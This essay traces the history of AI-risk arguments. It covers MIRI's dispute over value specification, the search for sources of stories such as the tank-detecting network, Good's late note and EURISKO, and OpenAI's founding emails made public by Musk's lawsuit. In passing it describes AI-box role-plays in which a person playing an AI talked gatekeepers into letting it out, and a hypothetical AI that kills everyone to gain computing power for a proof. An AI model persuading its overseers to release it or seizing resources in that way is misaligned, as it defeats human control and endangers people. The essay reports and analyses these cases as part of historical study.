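Both difficulties appear in texts from well before GPT-4. MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, which Barnett quotes at length, explains that understanding isn't enough, since people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and happily use contraceptives anyway. It also describes writing out people's full intentions for a machine as implausible, even for simple tasks. MIRI therefore didn't expect a superintelligence to fail to understand people, but it didn't consider caring the only hard part either. Bensinger didn't claim that it did. He said that in 2014 MIRI had settled on "value specification" as a name for a smallish but nontrivial part of the problem, and that its use of the term had probably been needlessly confusing.

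It is much less clear how MIRI divided the difficulty between the two. Soares said in 2017 that both were critical, but not which was harder. The passage that best supports Barnett is in *Magical Categories*, where Yudkowsky calls it a novice's mistake to see the problem as forcing an AI to do what people want when it would rather follow its own desires, and says that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication". That is hard to reconcile with the view that communicating the right values is the easy part. MIRI's defenders can answer that he meant communicating them to the part of the AI that sets its goals. The passage allows this reading, but it doesn't separate that step from teaching the AI the concept.

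MIRI also gets only limited support from Yudkowsky's passage about an AI that learns exactly what a smile is. The AI wires people's faces into permanent smiles because it cares about the goal it was given, and its makers chose a bad goal. The story fits Bensinger's point that a nice-sounding goal can go wrong under pressure, but it isn't about an AI that knows what people value and doesn't care. Bensinger's 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", has a similar problem. Its title sounds exactly like MIRI's later position, but Barnett argued that the genie in it cares too much about its instructions and not at all about what people meant by them. Bensinger mostly agreed, and added that he had written the essay before he joined MIRI and that some of its points were false or confusing.

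Whether GPT-4 solved the problem of value identification depends on how good the judgements have to be, and the old texts set different standards. In the 2007 essay, Yudkowsky wrote about capturing "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like the standard of an ordinary person. Less than a year later, in *Magical Categories*, he wrote that people would have to work through serious moral arguments to settle cases they had never imagined. GPT-4 comes much closer to the 2007 standard than to the 2008 one. In context, the sentence from Soares's 2016 paper is about the risk that an AI might lose track of a person's preferences as its picture of that person changed from something simple to a collection of cells and atoms. Sensible answers to moral questions don't show that anyone has solved that problem.

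Probably the best reading comes from a LessWrong member who reviewed Barnett's post. In about 2007, people in the community thought that a superintelligence could work out human values but would be too dangerous to ask, and they didn't expect anyone to have a safe machine that could do it first. This fits with Yudkowsky's praise in 2010 for someone's line that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Bensinger also acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early. On this reading, Barnett was right that something MIRI hadn't expected to have in time had arrived, and Yudkowsky was right that having it doesn't put good values into an AI.

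How much consulting a language model helps is a technical question that old essays can't settle. Bensinger asked what anyone gains by consulting GPT-4, since an AI could already ask a human. One commenter answered that a human would be too slow and would know too little about each decision, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decisions.

A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but said he had worded it carelessly. He restated one of his main ideas more clearly, saying that people on LessWrong around 2015 had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly and literally, and that language models don't behave like this. This version covers a larger group of people and a somewhat different prediction, so it can't replace the original claim about MIRI. His argument had begun to change as he restated it, even though the original was still online.

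### Tests for a reconstruction

The values dispute suggests that the most useful way to tell whether a later version of an argument recovers an earlier one is to find dated texts and read the sentences around each quotation. Both sides could produce short quotations that seemed decisive, and several of them looked weaker in context. Later notes and prefaces need their own dates, since a reader who opens *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* today sees Yudkowsky's 2024 explanation before his 2007 essay. Yudkowsky wished that someone had collected his past conversations so that he could search them and show how often he had separated prediction from preference. He may well have done so many times, but unrecorded conversations can't count for much against a published essay.

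It also helps to ask the people who held the view whether the new version is right. They can correct mistakes about what they believe now, as Soares did when he told Carlsmith that he was worried about a different class of AI. But commenting on a draft doesn't mean agreeing with it. Carlsmith thanked Yudkowsky, Soares, Karnofsky, Garfinkel and Muehlhauser for their input on his report, and they disagreed with each other about a great deal. People are also less reliable about what they used to believe, particularly when someone accuses them of having been wrong. An admission that weakens the speaker's own side, such as Bensinger's about his 2013 essay, deserves more trust than a denial.

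Finally, a reader can test the reconstruction by asking whether someone could have written it before the outcome was known. Yudkowsky's distinction between prediction and preference passes, because the 2006 email and the 2016 paper contain most of it. The claim that making an AI care was always nearly the whole problem does less well, since it doesn't appear in the older texts quoted in the dispute. Barnett's opposing reading has the same weakness. It separates an AI that understands human values from one that people can consult about them. There was little reason to draw that distinction before language models could answer moral questions, and he had to find it in texts whose writers mostly hadn't drawn it.

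New predictions avoid this difficulty. Barnett asked Soares to name a kind of moral reasoning that humans can do but AI models wouldn't manage by 2028. Soares suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with anything like Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more. He warned that this would only indirectly test the ability he cared about, but anyone with enough old text and computing power could try it.

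## Stories and claims that had no written source

The essay *Magical Categories* is still online with its date, so readers can argue about what it meant. People in the AI risk community also repeated some stories and claims for which nobody could produce a text, a program or a witness. A few were cautionary tales, and others were supposed to be evidence about how AI would develop. People have since searched for the sources of several, with mixed results.

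### The neural network that learned the weather

In August 2008 Yudkowsky told a story in which the US Army wants a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers train the network on 50 photos of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then sorts another 100 photos without a mistake, but does no better than chance when the Pentagon tries it on new ones. The researchers took the tank photos on cloudy days and the photos of empty forest on sunny days, so the network has learned to recognise the weather.

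Yudkowsky used a similar version in his chapter for the Oxford collection. He wanted to show that a learner can get every example right and still learn the wrong concept, which was also his point about smiling faces. He said he had seen several versions but never found the original, and he called the story a parable that might or might not be true.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought AI safety researchers could use a proper source for such a good example, but he and several others searched for more than five years without finding one. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, he collected dozens of versions of the story, which differ in almost every detail. The research takes place in the 1960s, in the 1980s or during the Gulf War, and the tanks are American, Soviet or plywood. The network detects clouds, shadows, the time of day or a difference in film processing. One man remembered a version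 about pigeons that he heard in 1984.

The oldest printed version of the tank story that Gwern found is from 1992, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart introduced it as a "legend". In a book published the same year, Hubert Dreyfus told it again in nearly the same words but left out "legend". Jeff Kaufman, who noticed this change, did his own search. In *Detecting Tanks*, he considered whether the story came from a widely reused dataset, but ruled this out because the Dreyfus version is older than the dataset.

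#### A question from the audience

The best lead came from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who emailed Yudkowsky in February 2013 to say that he was the source of the story. About fifty years earlier, he had heard someone present a paper in Los Angeles on a network that detected tanks. Fredkin stood up afterwards and said that the picture with tanks was obviously from a sunny day and the one without them from a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones.

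Gwern thinks the speaker was probably describing work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, who built a tank detector for the Army at Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Their 1964 paper doesn't mention any such failure. A report on the same project describes a processing step that removed absolute brightness from the images, so their network may have been unable to make the mistake Fredkin suggested. In 1991 Kanal recalled that the method had worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. If Gwern is right, the people who could have corrected the story weren't allowed to publish their results, and others came to repeat Fredkin's question as a finding.

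Some of this is guesswork. Fredkin didn't name the speaker, and he was remembering a remark from half a century earlier. Gwern argues that Fredkin would have heard if anyone had proved him right, but classification would also have hidden a failure. Still, the incident probably never happened as people tell it. Nobody has found a report of the failure from the time, and the only documented project that resembles the story seems to have gone well.

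The lesson still holds, because researchers have documented real cases of the same problem, which they call dataset bias. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros took a program that had learned to recognise cars from one collection of photos and tested it on another. Its accuracy fell from 57% to 36%. In 2019 other researchers described an image classifier that recognised horses partly by a copyright watermark on the photos. Even true examples can get distorted. Researchers deliberately trained a bad network that told wolves from dogs by looking for snow, to see whether users would notice, but people often describe the flaw as an accident.

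Gwern wants people to stop telling the tank story. He thinks it exaggerates dataset bias, since an accuracy of 36% is poor but far from useless. Modern researchers also routinely vary the brightness of training images and check which parts of a picture a network relies on. He also thinks the story distracts from the larger danger of an AI that pursues the wrong goal. This is a fair criticism of how Yudkowsky used it. The network in the story fails when the Pentagon tests it, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that would be very competent at getting something nobody wanted, and the story can't show how likely that is.

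### Minsky and the Riemann hypothesis

In another well-known example, people ask an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that was then unproven. To get more computing power, the AI turns the Earth, or the whole solar system, into computers, killing everyone in the process. Many people know the example from the standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which credits the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research.

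The example is hard to trace to a source earlier than the textbook. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, in slightly different words, and refers readers to a page of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) for a longer discussion. Muehlhauser's timeline in *AI Risk and Opportunity* lists Minsky's 1984 afterword to Vernor Vinge's novella *True Names* as further reading on machines whose goals go wrong, but doesn't mention the Riemann hypothesis. Neither page identifies anything by Minsky that contains the example.

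Minsky may well have said it in a lecture or a conversation. He liked to tell stories about machines that learn the wrong thing. In a 2011 recording he described a friend in Italy whose machine could tell Bach's chorales from those of conservatory students. Minsky looked through the scores and saw that the two sets had different notes in one corner of the page, and his friend confirmed that the machine was using them. He then told the tank story, which he set at an unnamed American research institution. People can easily credit an engaging speaker with a story he only passed on, or fail to credit him with one he made up.

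The attribution to Minsky has a respectable secondary source but no first-hand one. For most purposes this doesn't matter, because readers can check the argument themselves. If an AI cares only about a proof, and more computers would make a proof more likely, its goal gives it no reason to leave people alone. Someone could object that a sensible designer would add limits, or that the AI would stop once it had the proof, and knowing that the example came from Minsky wouldn't help answer either objection. The same is true of the paperclip maximizer, whose first author is also uncertain.

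The attribution to Minsky does matter when someone cites the example as proof that a founder of the field feared this outcome early on. The phrase "once suggested" in a textbook is weak support for that historical claim. The 1984 afterword would be a better source because readers can look it up.

### I. J. Good's change of mind

I. J. Good, the statistician who described the "intelligence explosion", began his best-known paper, published in 1965, with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His work influenced people who instead think such a machine would kill everyone. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat found that Good had apparently come to agree with them.

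*Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, recounts his visit to Virginia Tech, where Good had taught, after Good's death in 2009. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend, recalled that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She gave Barrat some papers, including a short autobiography that Good had written in 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, and Barrat thought probably only Pendleton knew it existed.

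Good wrote about himself in the third person. He now suspected that the word "survival" in his famous sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings.

This is much better evidence than anyone has for the tank story. Barrat names the person who gave him the document, explains why Good wrote it and quotes the passage. But readers still depend on his copy. The IEEE Computer Society's online biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*, uses a text from 1995 and doesn't mention machines taking over. The guide to Virginia Tech's *Irving J. Good Papers* describes 14 boxes of material from 1925 to 2004, open to researchers, but doesn't list the autobiography separately. Barrat also gets some small facts wrong. He says Good was born in 1915 and worked in Hut 18 at Bletchley Park, the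 British codebreaking centre, while the society's biography gives 1916 and Hut 8. None of this suggests that he misquoted the note, but a scan of it would be useful.

#### How much Good had changed

Barrat calls the note a U-turn, which is a little too strong. Good wrote that he "suspects" the word should be different, and he had known about the danger for decades. In 1959, according to *AI Risk and Opportunity*, he wrote that machines designing better machines might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Barrat himself points out that people usually leave out the condition at the end of the 1965 paper's most famous sentence. The ultraintelligent machine is the last invention anyone need make, *provided* it is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

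In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. By 1998 he seems to have changed his mind about how likely a bad outcome was, and his reason was competition between countries.

A named person has seen the note and quoted it, so the source is partly found. Good, who invented the idea, said in print at least three times that he took the danger seriously, but showing that he ended up expecting the worst requires the note. He was about 80 when he wrote it, and he gives only one sentence of reasoning, which is little help in deciding whether his suspicion was right.

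### EURISKO

People in the early debates about hard takeoff treated EURISKO as evidence about when or how AI will improve itself, whereas hardly anyone would change their estimate because of a story about tanks.

Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher at Stanford, first wrote AM, a program that started from set theory and used heuristics, or rules of thumb about what to try next, to rediscover mathematical ideas such as prime numbers. Its successor, EURISKO, could also apply heuristics to its own heuristics to create new ones, which made it one of the few programs that seemed to improve itself. Lenat used it to design computer chips and, most famously, to play Traveller, a science fiction game in which players build fleets of spaceships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, he gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, from acceleration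 to meson guns. Its strange fleets won the national competition two years in a row, although the organisers changed the rules in between.

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO "may still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built". He used it as an example of self-improvement that starts and then stalls.

Other people couldn't check what EURISKO had really done. Lenat hadn't published the code, his papers avoided technical details, and in later decades he said he hadn't kept a copy. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Let's reimplement EURISKO* searched for what had become of the program and was baffled to find almost no follow-up work and no argument that the approach was a dead end. Another researcher, Ken Haase, claimed to have improved on it, but Yudkowsky disagreed, and the reader couldn't find Haase's thesis.

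The missing code mattered because Lenat had taken part in the work. The Alignment Forum entry on EURISKO describes how he left the program running overnight, looked at it in the morning and sometimes removed errors or heuristics that didn't look promising. The more often he did this, the more credit he deserves for EURISKO's success, and perhaps for its self-improvement.

#### The code turns up

In November 2023, about three months after Lenat died, a programmer found the code. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search began with a joke in Lenat's thesis. Lenat had listed the files that made up AM and told readers, "So if you want to steal AM, take all four files!" Searching for "AM" was hopeless, but searching for the file names led to SAILDART, a public archive of files from Stanford's old AI laboratory. It held Lenat's whole directory, including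 EURISKO and material for Traveller. The archive had kept his files behind a password while he was alive, so earlier searches couldn't have found them.

At first White_Flame thought the code looked complete but hadn't tried to run it. Another programmer later got EURISKO working in a modern version of Interlisp, the language Lenat had used, "with almost no changes".

The source code for EURISKO has now been found, but it had not been when the program was cited in these debates. Getting the program to run is only the first step in checking the story. Somebody would then have to give it the Traveller rules, leave it alone and see what fleets it designs. Lenat also continued to work at Xerox, and a person who later worked for him recalled a saved copy of the computer's memory there that Lenat had been modifying for three years. That copy has probably been lost, so the Stanford files may not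 include his last version. Stanford's library also holds a three-page assessment from the time, *Revuew of Doug Lenat's EURISKO Project* (Hayes-Roth, 1983; the spelling is the catalogue's), which historians can compare with the code.

The reports about EURISKO do little to settle the argument about hard takeoff, even if they are all true. People who expect a hard takeoff can say that EURISKO stalled because it was too weak and that a better program would keep going, while sceptics can say that it stalled because self-improvement usually does. People could have made both points in 2008 without the code. With the code, they can at least try to find out where the program gets stuck, why, and whether more computing power makes a difference.

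### Evidence that insiders kept to themselves

Sometimes a written source exists but its owner won't share it. Timelines records that Yudkowsky played the AI in two AI-box role-plays, in March and July 2002, and that both opponents let him out. The players withheld the transcripts, so nobody else could weigh the results as evidence.

A more important claim of this kind was that MIRI had private evidence for short timelines, the community's term for estimates that AGI will arrive soon. Some people believed this, understandably, since MIRI kept most of its research secret and its leaders were plainly worried about time. The belief mattered in practice because someone who thinks AGI is ten years away may choose a different career from someone who thinks it is forty years away.

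One account of a private conversation contradicts the belief that MIRI had private information about short timelines. A LessWrong member, who appears in the conversation as Jess, posted an edited excerpt under one of Yudkowsky's posts. In it, an anonymous participant, "X", said that Yudkowsky couldn't share his private information "because there really isn't any". X had once assumed that MIRI had some, but after an earlier conversation came to believe that its people "were just feeding numbers to each other".

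When colleagues have all heard the same rumour, each other's worry about it isn't further evidence. Suppose three colleagues each think there is a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, which is odds of 1 to 9. They all hear the same rumour about a new result, which should double the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Each then notices that the other two have become more worried, counts this as two more pieces of evidence, and doubles the odds twice more. They end up at 8 to 9, or about 47%, because of one rumour. If each had heard a different rumour, and all three were equally informative, 47% would have been right. An outsider who hears only the final number can't tell whether it came from one rumour or three.

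#### How far to believe the account

X's account is weak evidence by itself. X is anonymous, was describing a conclusion drawn from another conversation, and didn't claim to have seen MIRI's reasoning. X was also scathing about Yudkowsky throughout. Jess had removed some names from the transcript and asked readers not to treat it as a set of public claims, because arguing for all of them convincingly would be difficult and slow.

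The conversation also contains a different version. X said that information had come from Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei, someone at Open Philanthropy and Gwern, but doubted that it had driven the estimates. Jess said that Yudkowsky had several sources for his change of view and that OpenAI had something like a model behind its own short timelines. According to Jess, Yudkowsky and Soares relied more on ideas about how AGI might work, and thought they had some of the relevant ideas themselves. X accepted that this made the picture more nuanced. Jess added that Yudkowsky and Soares kept these ideas to themselves because of the supposed danger, so nobody could check their work and it looked to outsiders like "a lot of nothing". X called this "a shocking failure of rationality", and Jess agreed.

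The two accounts of the evidence still conflict. According to X, it never existed, while Jess's account is that MIRI's leaders had some, perhaps not very good, and withheld it. Nothing in the transcript settles the question, and neither Yudkowsky nor Soares took part in the conversation.

A commenter gave the best defense of MIRI, arguing that some ideas may be too dangerous to publish and that people still need money to work on them. Yudkowsky had publicly shown that he understood the alignment problem, and donors had more or less given him tenure, which the commenter said may be the next best thing to seeing the secret work. But the commenter thought outsiders shouldn't take instructions from people whose reasons they can't see, even if those people deserve funding. Jess didn't object to the tenure but suggested that someone with a secret could still demonstrate what it makes possible,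 let an independent person evaluate it, or publish impressive work of a similar kind. Jess added that many AI researchers say they have important secrets, so without such evidence outsiders should put the chance that any one of them holds the key to AGI at about zero.

This answer is hard to improve on. It doesn't settle whether there was any private evidence, but a person choosing a career shouldn't have given much weight to rumours of it either way.

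The case for short timelines also didn't depend on a secret. In the same discussion, a commenter publicly suggested, in a single sentence, that machine learning might extract the patterns of human reasoning from human culture and put them into a language model, which would then be generally intelligent. Jess disagreed and expected such a system to produce imitations that lacked certain kinds of understanding. The progress of language models since then has favoured the commenter's view, but it doesn't show what MIRI knew, because a forecast can turn out well even if the forecaster had poor reasons for it.

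### The verdicts

| Story or claim | What a search found | Verdict | Does the point survive without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network learned the weather instead of tanks | A question at a talk in the 1960s, and a similar project with no reported failure | Probably never existed as told | Yes, there are documented cases of dataset bias |
| Minsky's machine and the Riemann hypothesis | A textbook's attribution, but no text by Minsky | Partly found | Yes as an argument, but not as proof of what Minsky feared |
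| Good's change of mind | A note from 1998, quoted by Barrat | Partly found | His concern does, but his late pessimism depends on the note |
| EURISKO improved itself | The code, recovered in 2023 and since run | Source found, results not yet reproduced | It was always a single, ambiguous case |
| The AI-box role-plays of 2002 | Dates and outcomes | Withheld | No |
| MIRI's private evidence for short timelines | Two conflicting accounts in one conversation | Open: withheld, or never existed | Yes, people could argue for short timelines in public |

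The lack of a written source mattered least for examples that people used to explain an idea, because a reader can judge the Riemann story without knowing who thought of it. It mattered more for claims that people offered as evidence. The code for EURISKO, the transcripts of the role-plays and the reasons for MIRI's estimates were all missing, and nobody could learn much from these claims without them.

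Retelling also tended to make claims stronger. Fredkin raised a possibility, which later versions reported as a discovery. Dreyfus dropped the word "legend" within a year, and later accounts turned Good's suspicion into a change of mind. Yudkowsky kept the warning when he repeated the tank story, but the next person to tell it could easily leave it out.

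## Private strategy documents from the founding of OpenAI

Outsiders could learn little besides rumours about why MIRI's leaders expected AGI soon. They can learn much more about how OpenAI's founders reasoned, because Elon Musk sued the company and both sides published emails, text messages and diary entries to support their case, including some that the writers had never meant anyone else to read.

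Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, suggested the project to Musk by email on 25 May 2015. He thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation". Altman's argument omits the risk that a second developer could make the race more dangerous, which Bostrom discussed at length in his 2017 paper on openness. If Altman and Musk had an answer, they seem to have given it in conversation rather than in writing.

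### How the papers became public

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. In his 2024 lawsuit, he accused OpenAI of having become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded on 5 March by publishing some of the founders' old emails. Musk's side filed many more that November. According to The Verge (2024), these emails were meant to show an anticompetitive partnership with Microsoft but mostly revealed power struggles between Musk and Altman. OpenAI then released a second set of emails with its own timeline.

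Musk's lawyers also obtained the private journal of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted from it in her January 2026 order sending the case to trial. OpenAI complained that Musk was cherry-picking, and published longer extracts itself.

The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), nine jurors deliberated for only two hours before finding that Musk had sued too late. The judge adopted their advisory verdict on 18 May and dismissed his claims, so the trial didn't settle which side had read the papers correctly. According to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*, Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality", and The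 American Bazaar quoted his promise to appeal to the Ninth Circuit. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested he might struggle on appeal, because the time limit was a question of fact and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer.

### What "open" meant

OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015. It wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", a phrase that MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted from OpenAI's website. Three days earlier, Musk and Altman had exchanged drafts that described spreading the technology "as broadly as possible" and didn't mention safety. Somebody added "safely" before the launch, but the emails don't show who or why.

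On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket. He also warned that open-sourcing AI was no cure-all and might be "actually very dangerous", and linked to a blog post by Scott Alexander. Hassabis's name was missing from the version released in 2024, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) shows that he was the sender. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher who had left Google to join them.

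Sutskever replied within about an hour, summarising Alexander's argument. If there is a hard takeoff and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then sharing everything would let an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI that takes off. Sutskever concluded that it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup" five minutes later.

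OpenAI (2024) published this exchange as evidence that Musk "understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". He did agree to that, but the reason Sutskever gave him was safety, so his "Yup" doesn't show that he also accepted secrecy for commercial reasons. When Microsoft got an exclusive licence to OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, Musk wrote publicly that this seemed "the opposite of open". He told Altman privately that OpenAI should at least change its name, according to The Verge's list of trial exhibits, *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman*.

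The January email, sent three weeks after the launch, was consistent with Altman's plans since the previous summer to hold some things back. In November 2015 he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI also hinted at limits in public. It wrote on an early mission page that it expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns. Open Philanthropy kept a copy of the page.

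| Date | Document | Public at the time? | Position on openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | No | Keep discussing which work to open-source |
| October 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | No | A safety board would hold a "second key" for dangerous releases |
| December 2015 | Launch announcement | Yes | Distribute AI as broadly as is safe |
| January 2016 | Sutskever's email | No | Share everything for now, and less as AI gets closer |
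| March 2016 | Brockman's draft answer to *Wired* | Meant to be | Give research away for now, but perhaps not dangerous technology |
| Probably about 2017 | Mission page | Yes | Some technologies will stay private for safety |
| April 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Yes | Safety and security concerns will reduce publishing |

The public and private positions on openness were therefore fairly close, but the reasons for them differed more. In the January email, Sutskever added in brackets that sharing everything was definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI cut the quotation off just before this in the main text of its 2024 post. Musk had also written that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. The founders may well have believed in openness too, but a researcher deciding whether to join couldn't have known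 that they also saw it as a way to recruit.

Competition gave them another reason to be less open. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google, publishing its research might just help Google "for free". Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman and told them Karpathy was exactly right. The charter, published about ten weeks later, mentions only safety and security as reasons to publish less. OpenAI's leaders had heard Karpathy's reason by then, but that doesn't prove that OpenAI had adopted it.

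The argument that persuaded Sutskever was already public in Alexander's post, and only the founders' agreement with it was private. Sutskever didn't say how likely he thought a hard takeoff was, how they would know that AI was close, or who would decide. Outsiders could have pressed him on these points if he had posted the same paragraph on OpenAI's website.

### The argument that changed the company

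The founders' reasoning about computing power had a much larger effect on what they did. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that people couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, which come from top people. Large clusters of computers were worth having but less important. By June 2017 he was writing that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. On 12 July he set out an argument that runs roughly like this:

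1. Breakthroughs in AI have consistently come from models that take 7 to 10 days to train. Researchers lose track of longer experiments, and if a model trains faster than that they use a bigger one.
2. The available hardware therefore limits what they can discover.
3. Hardware for deep learning will probably get ten times faster each year for the next four or five years.
4. In as little as four years, an overnight experiment could be big enough to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. Finding that algorithm would take another two to four years.
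5. People can ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, so OpenAI needs a great deal of money and the best machines.

Sutskever also expected AI to solve robotics completely within three years, which was far too optimistic. But the argument seems to have worked. The next day Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be now. Brockman said that he and Sutskever agreed.

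OpenAI explained this publicly in March 2019, when it announced a "capped-profit" company and said it would need many billions of dollars, largely for computing. For about twenty months before then, outsiders trying to predict how AI companies would behave did not know one of the main reasons for OpenAI's change of direction. The 2018 charter had mentioned only "substantial resources".

The founders also considered plans that appear in neither the launch announcement nor the charter. On 21 July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI ambitions and warned that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. Brockman proposed a nonprofit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project (when: ??)". In January 2018 the founders discussed an initial coin offering, in which a company raises money by selling new cryptocurrency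 tokens. Altman told Musk that members of the safety team had a lot of concerns about the offering, and that he would stress to staff that it was confidential. Ten days later Musk refused to support it. OpenAI now says he had agreed to it earlier that month, but only his refusal is clear from the published emails.

Outsiders had poor information about OpenAI's funding from the beginning. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He promised to cover whatever other donors didn't provide. By OpenAI's count, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from others, so the announced figure was about seven times the amount raised.

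People still disagree about how much Musk contributed. OPB puts it at $38 million, The Verge put it at between $50 million and $100 million in 2024, and Musk wrote in 2023 that he had given about $100 million. The full list of his contributions in the trial exhibits should settle the question.

### Control and the fear of DeepMind

Once the founders agreed on a for-profit, they had to decide who would control it. In September 2017, Sutskever and Brockman proposed an ownership table that gave Musk 51.2% and the other three founders about 11% each. Musk told them that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

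On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They argued that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which they and Musk both feared Hassabis might create, so it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but they wrote that he had shown them in the negotiations that absolute control mattered a great deal to him. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was a fool paying for their startup.

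OpenAI says it rejected Musk's terms because giving one person control was contrary to its mission. Musk's side argues that the others wanted to get rich without him, and can quote Brockman's journal from the same month, in which he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" According to a Fortune article from the first day of the trial (2026), Brockman also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" their ability to choose and "the economics".

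Money influenced Sutskever and Brockman, but not always in the direction Musk's side suggests. In the September email, they admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. They said this was why they hadn't objected to Musk's control earlier, since they thought their shares were good enough. But in the journal, money is a reason to refuse his terms. They probably cared about both money and the mission, and didn't clearly separate the two.

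They also admitted that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success" because it seemed so hubristic. OpenAI was then almost two years old and existed to build AGI safely. People in the AI risk community had been arguing about who should build AGI since at least the 1990s, and the founders had picked up some of their vocabulary. In notes of a call that September, Sutskever suggested the mission "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". But in the published emails, the founders mostly take the danger of AGI for granted and discuss who should build it first.

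Musk feared DeepMind intensely. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his complaint in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". In an answer he drafted for a *New York Times* columnist that spring, he said more generally that no one company or person should control AI. At the trial Brockman described Musk as "fixated" on Hassabis, according to a summary by AI Directory. That description fits Musk's emails, but it omits that Brockman had told Musk in writing that he shared the worry. The emails contain very little evidence that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator.

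Some of the private reasoning reached the public almost unchanged. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". In its charter that April, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. DeepMind was the obvious candidate. Readers of the charter couldn't have known that two of OpenAI's founders had recently worried about a dictatorship under DeepMind's leader. Those founders might therefore have doubted that DeepMind would qualify.

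### What the lawyers left out

Both sides chose their evidence to win a case. Musk's lawyers told the court that on a 2017 call he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes the notes of that call, in which Musk asked how to move *from* a nonprofit to something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp". By B-corp the founders meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Musk did want to keep the nonprofit in some form and not "lose moral high ground", but his lawyers left out that he was discussing how to turn OpenAI into a company.

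Brockman's journal entry for 6 November 2017 is harder to interpret. He wrote that they couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they became a B-corp three months later "then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide his plans. OpenAI replies that Musk had demanded such a commitment, and that Brockman and Sutskever refused to make it because it would have been deceptive. The longer extract supports OpenAI's account.

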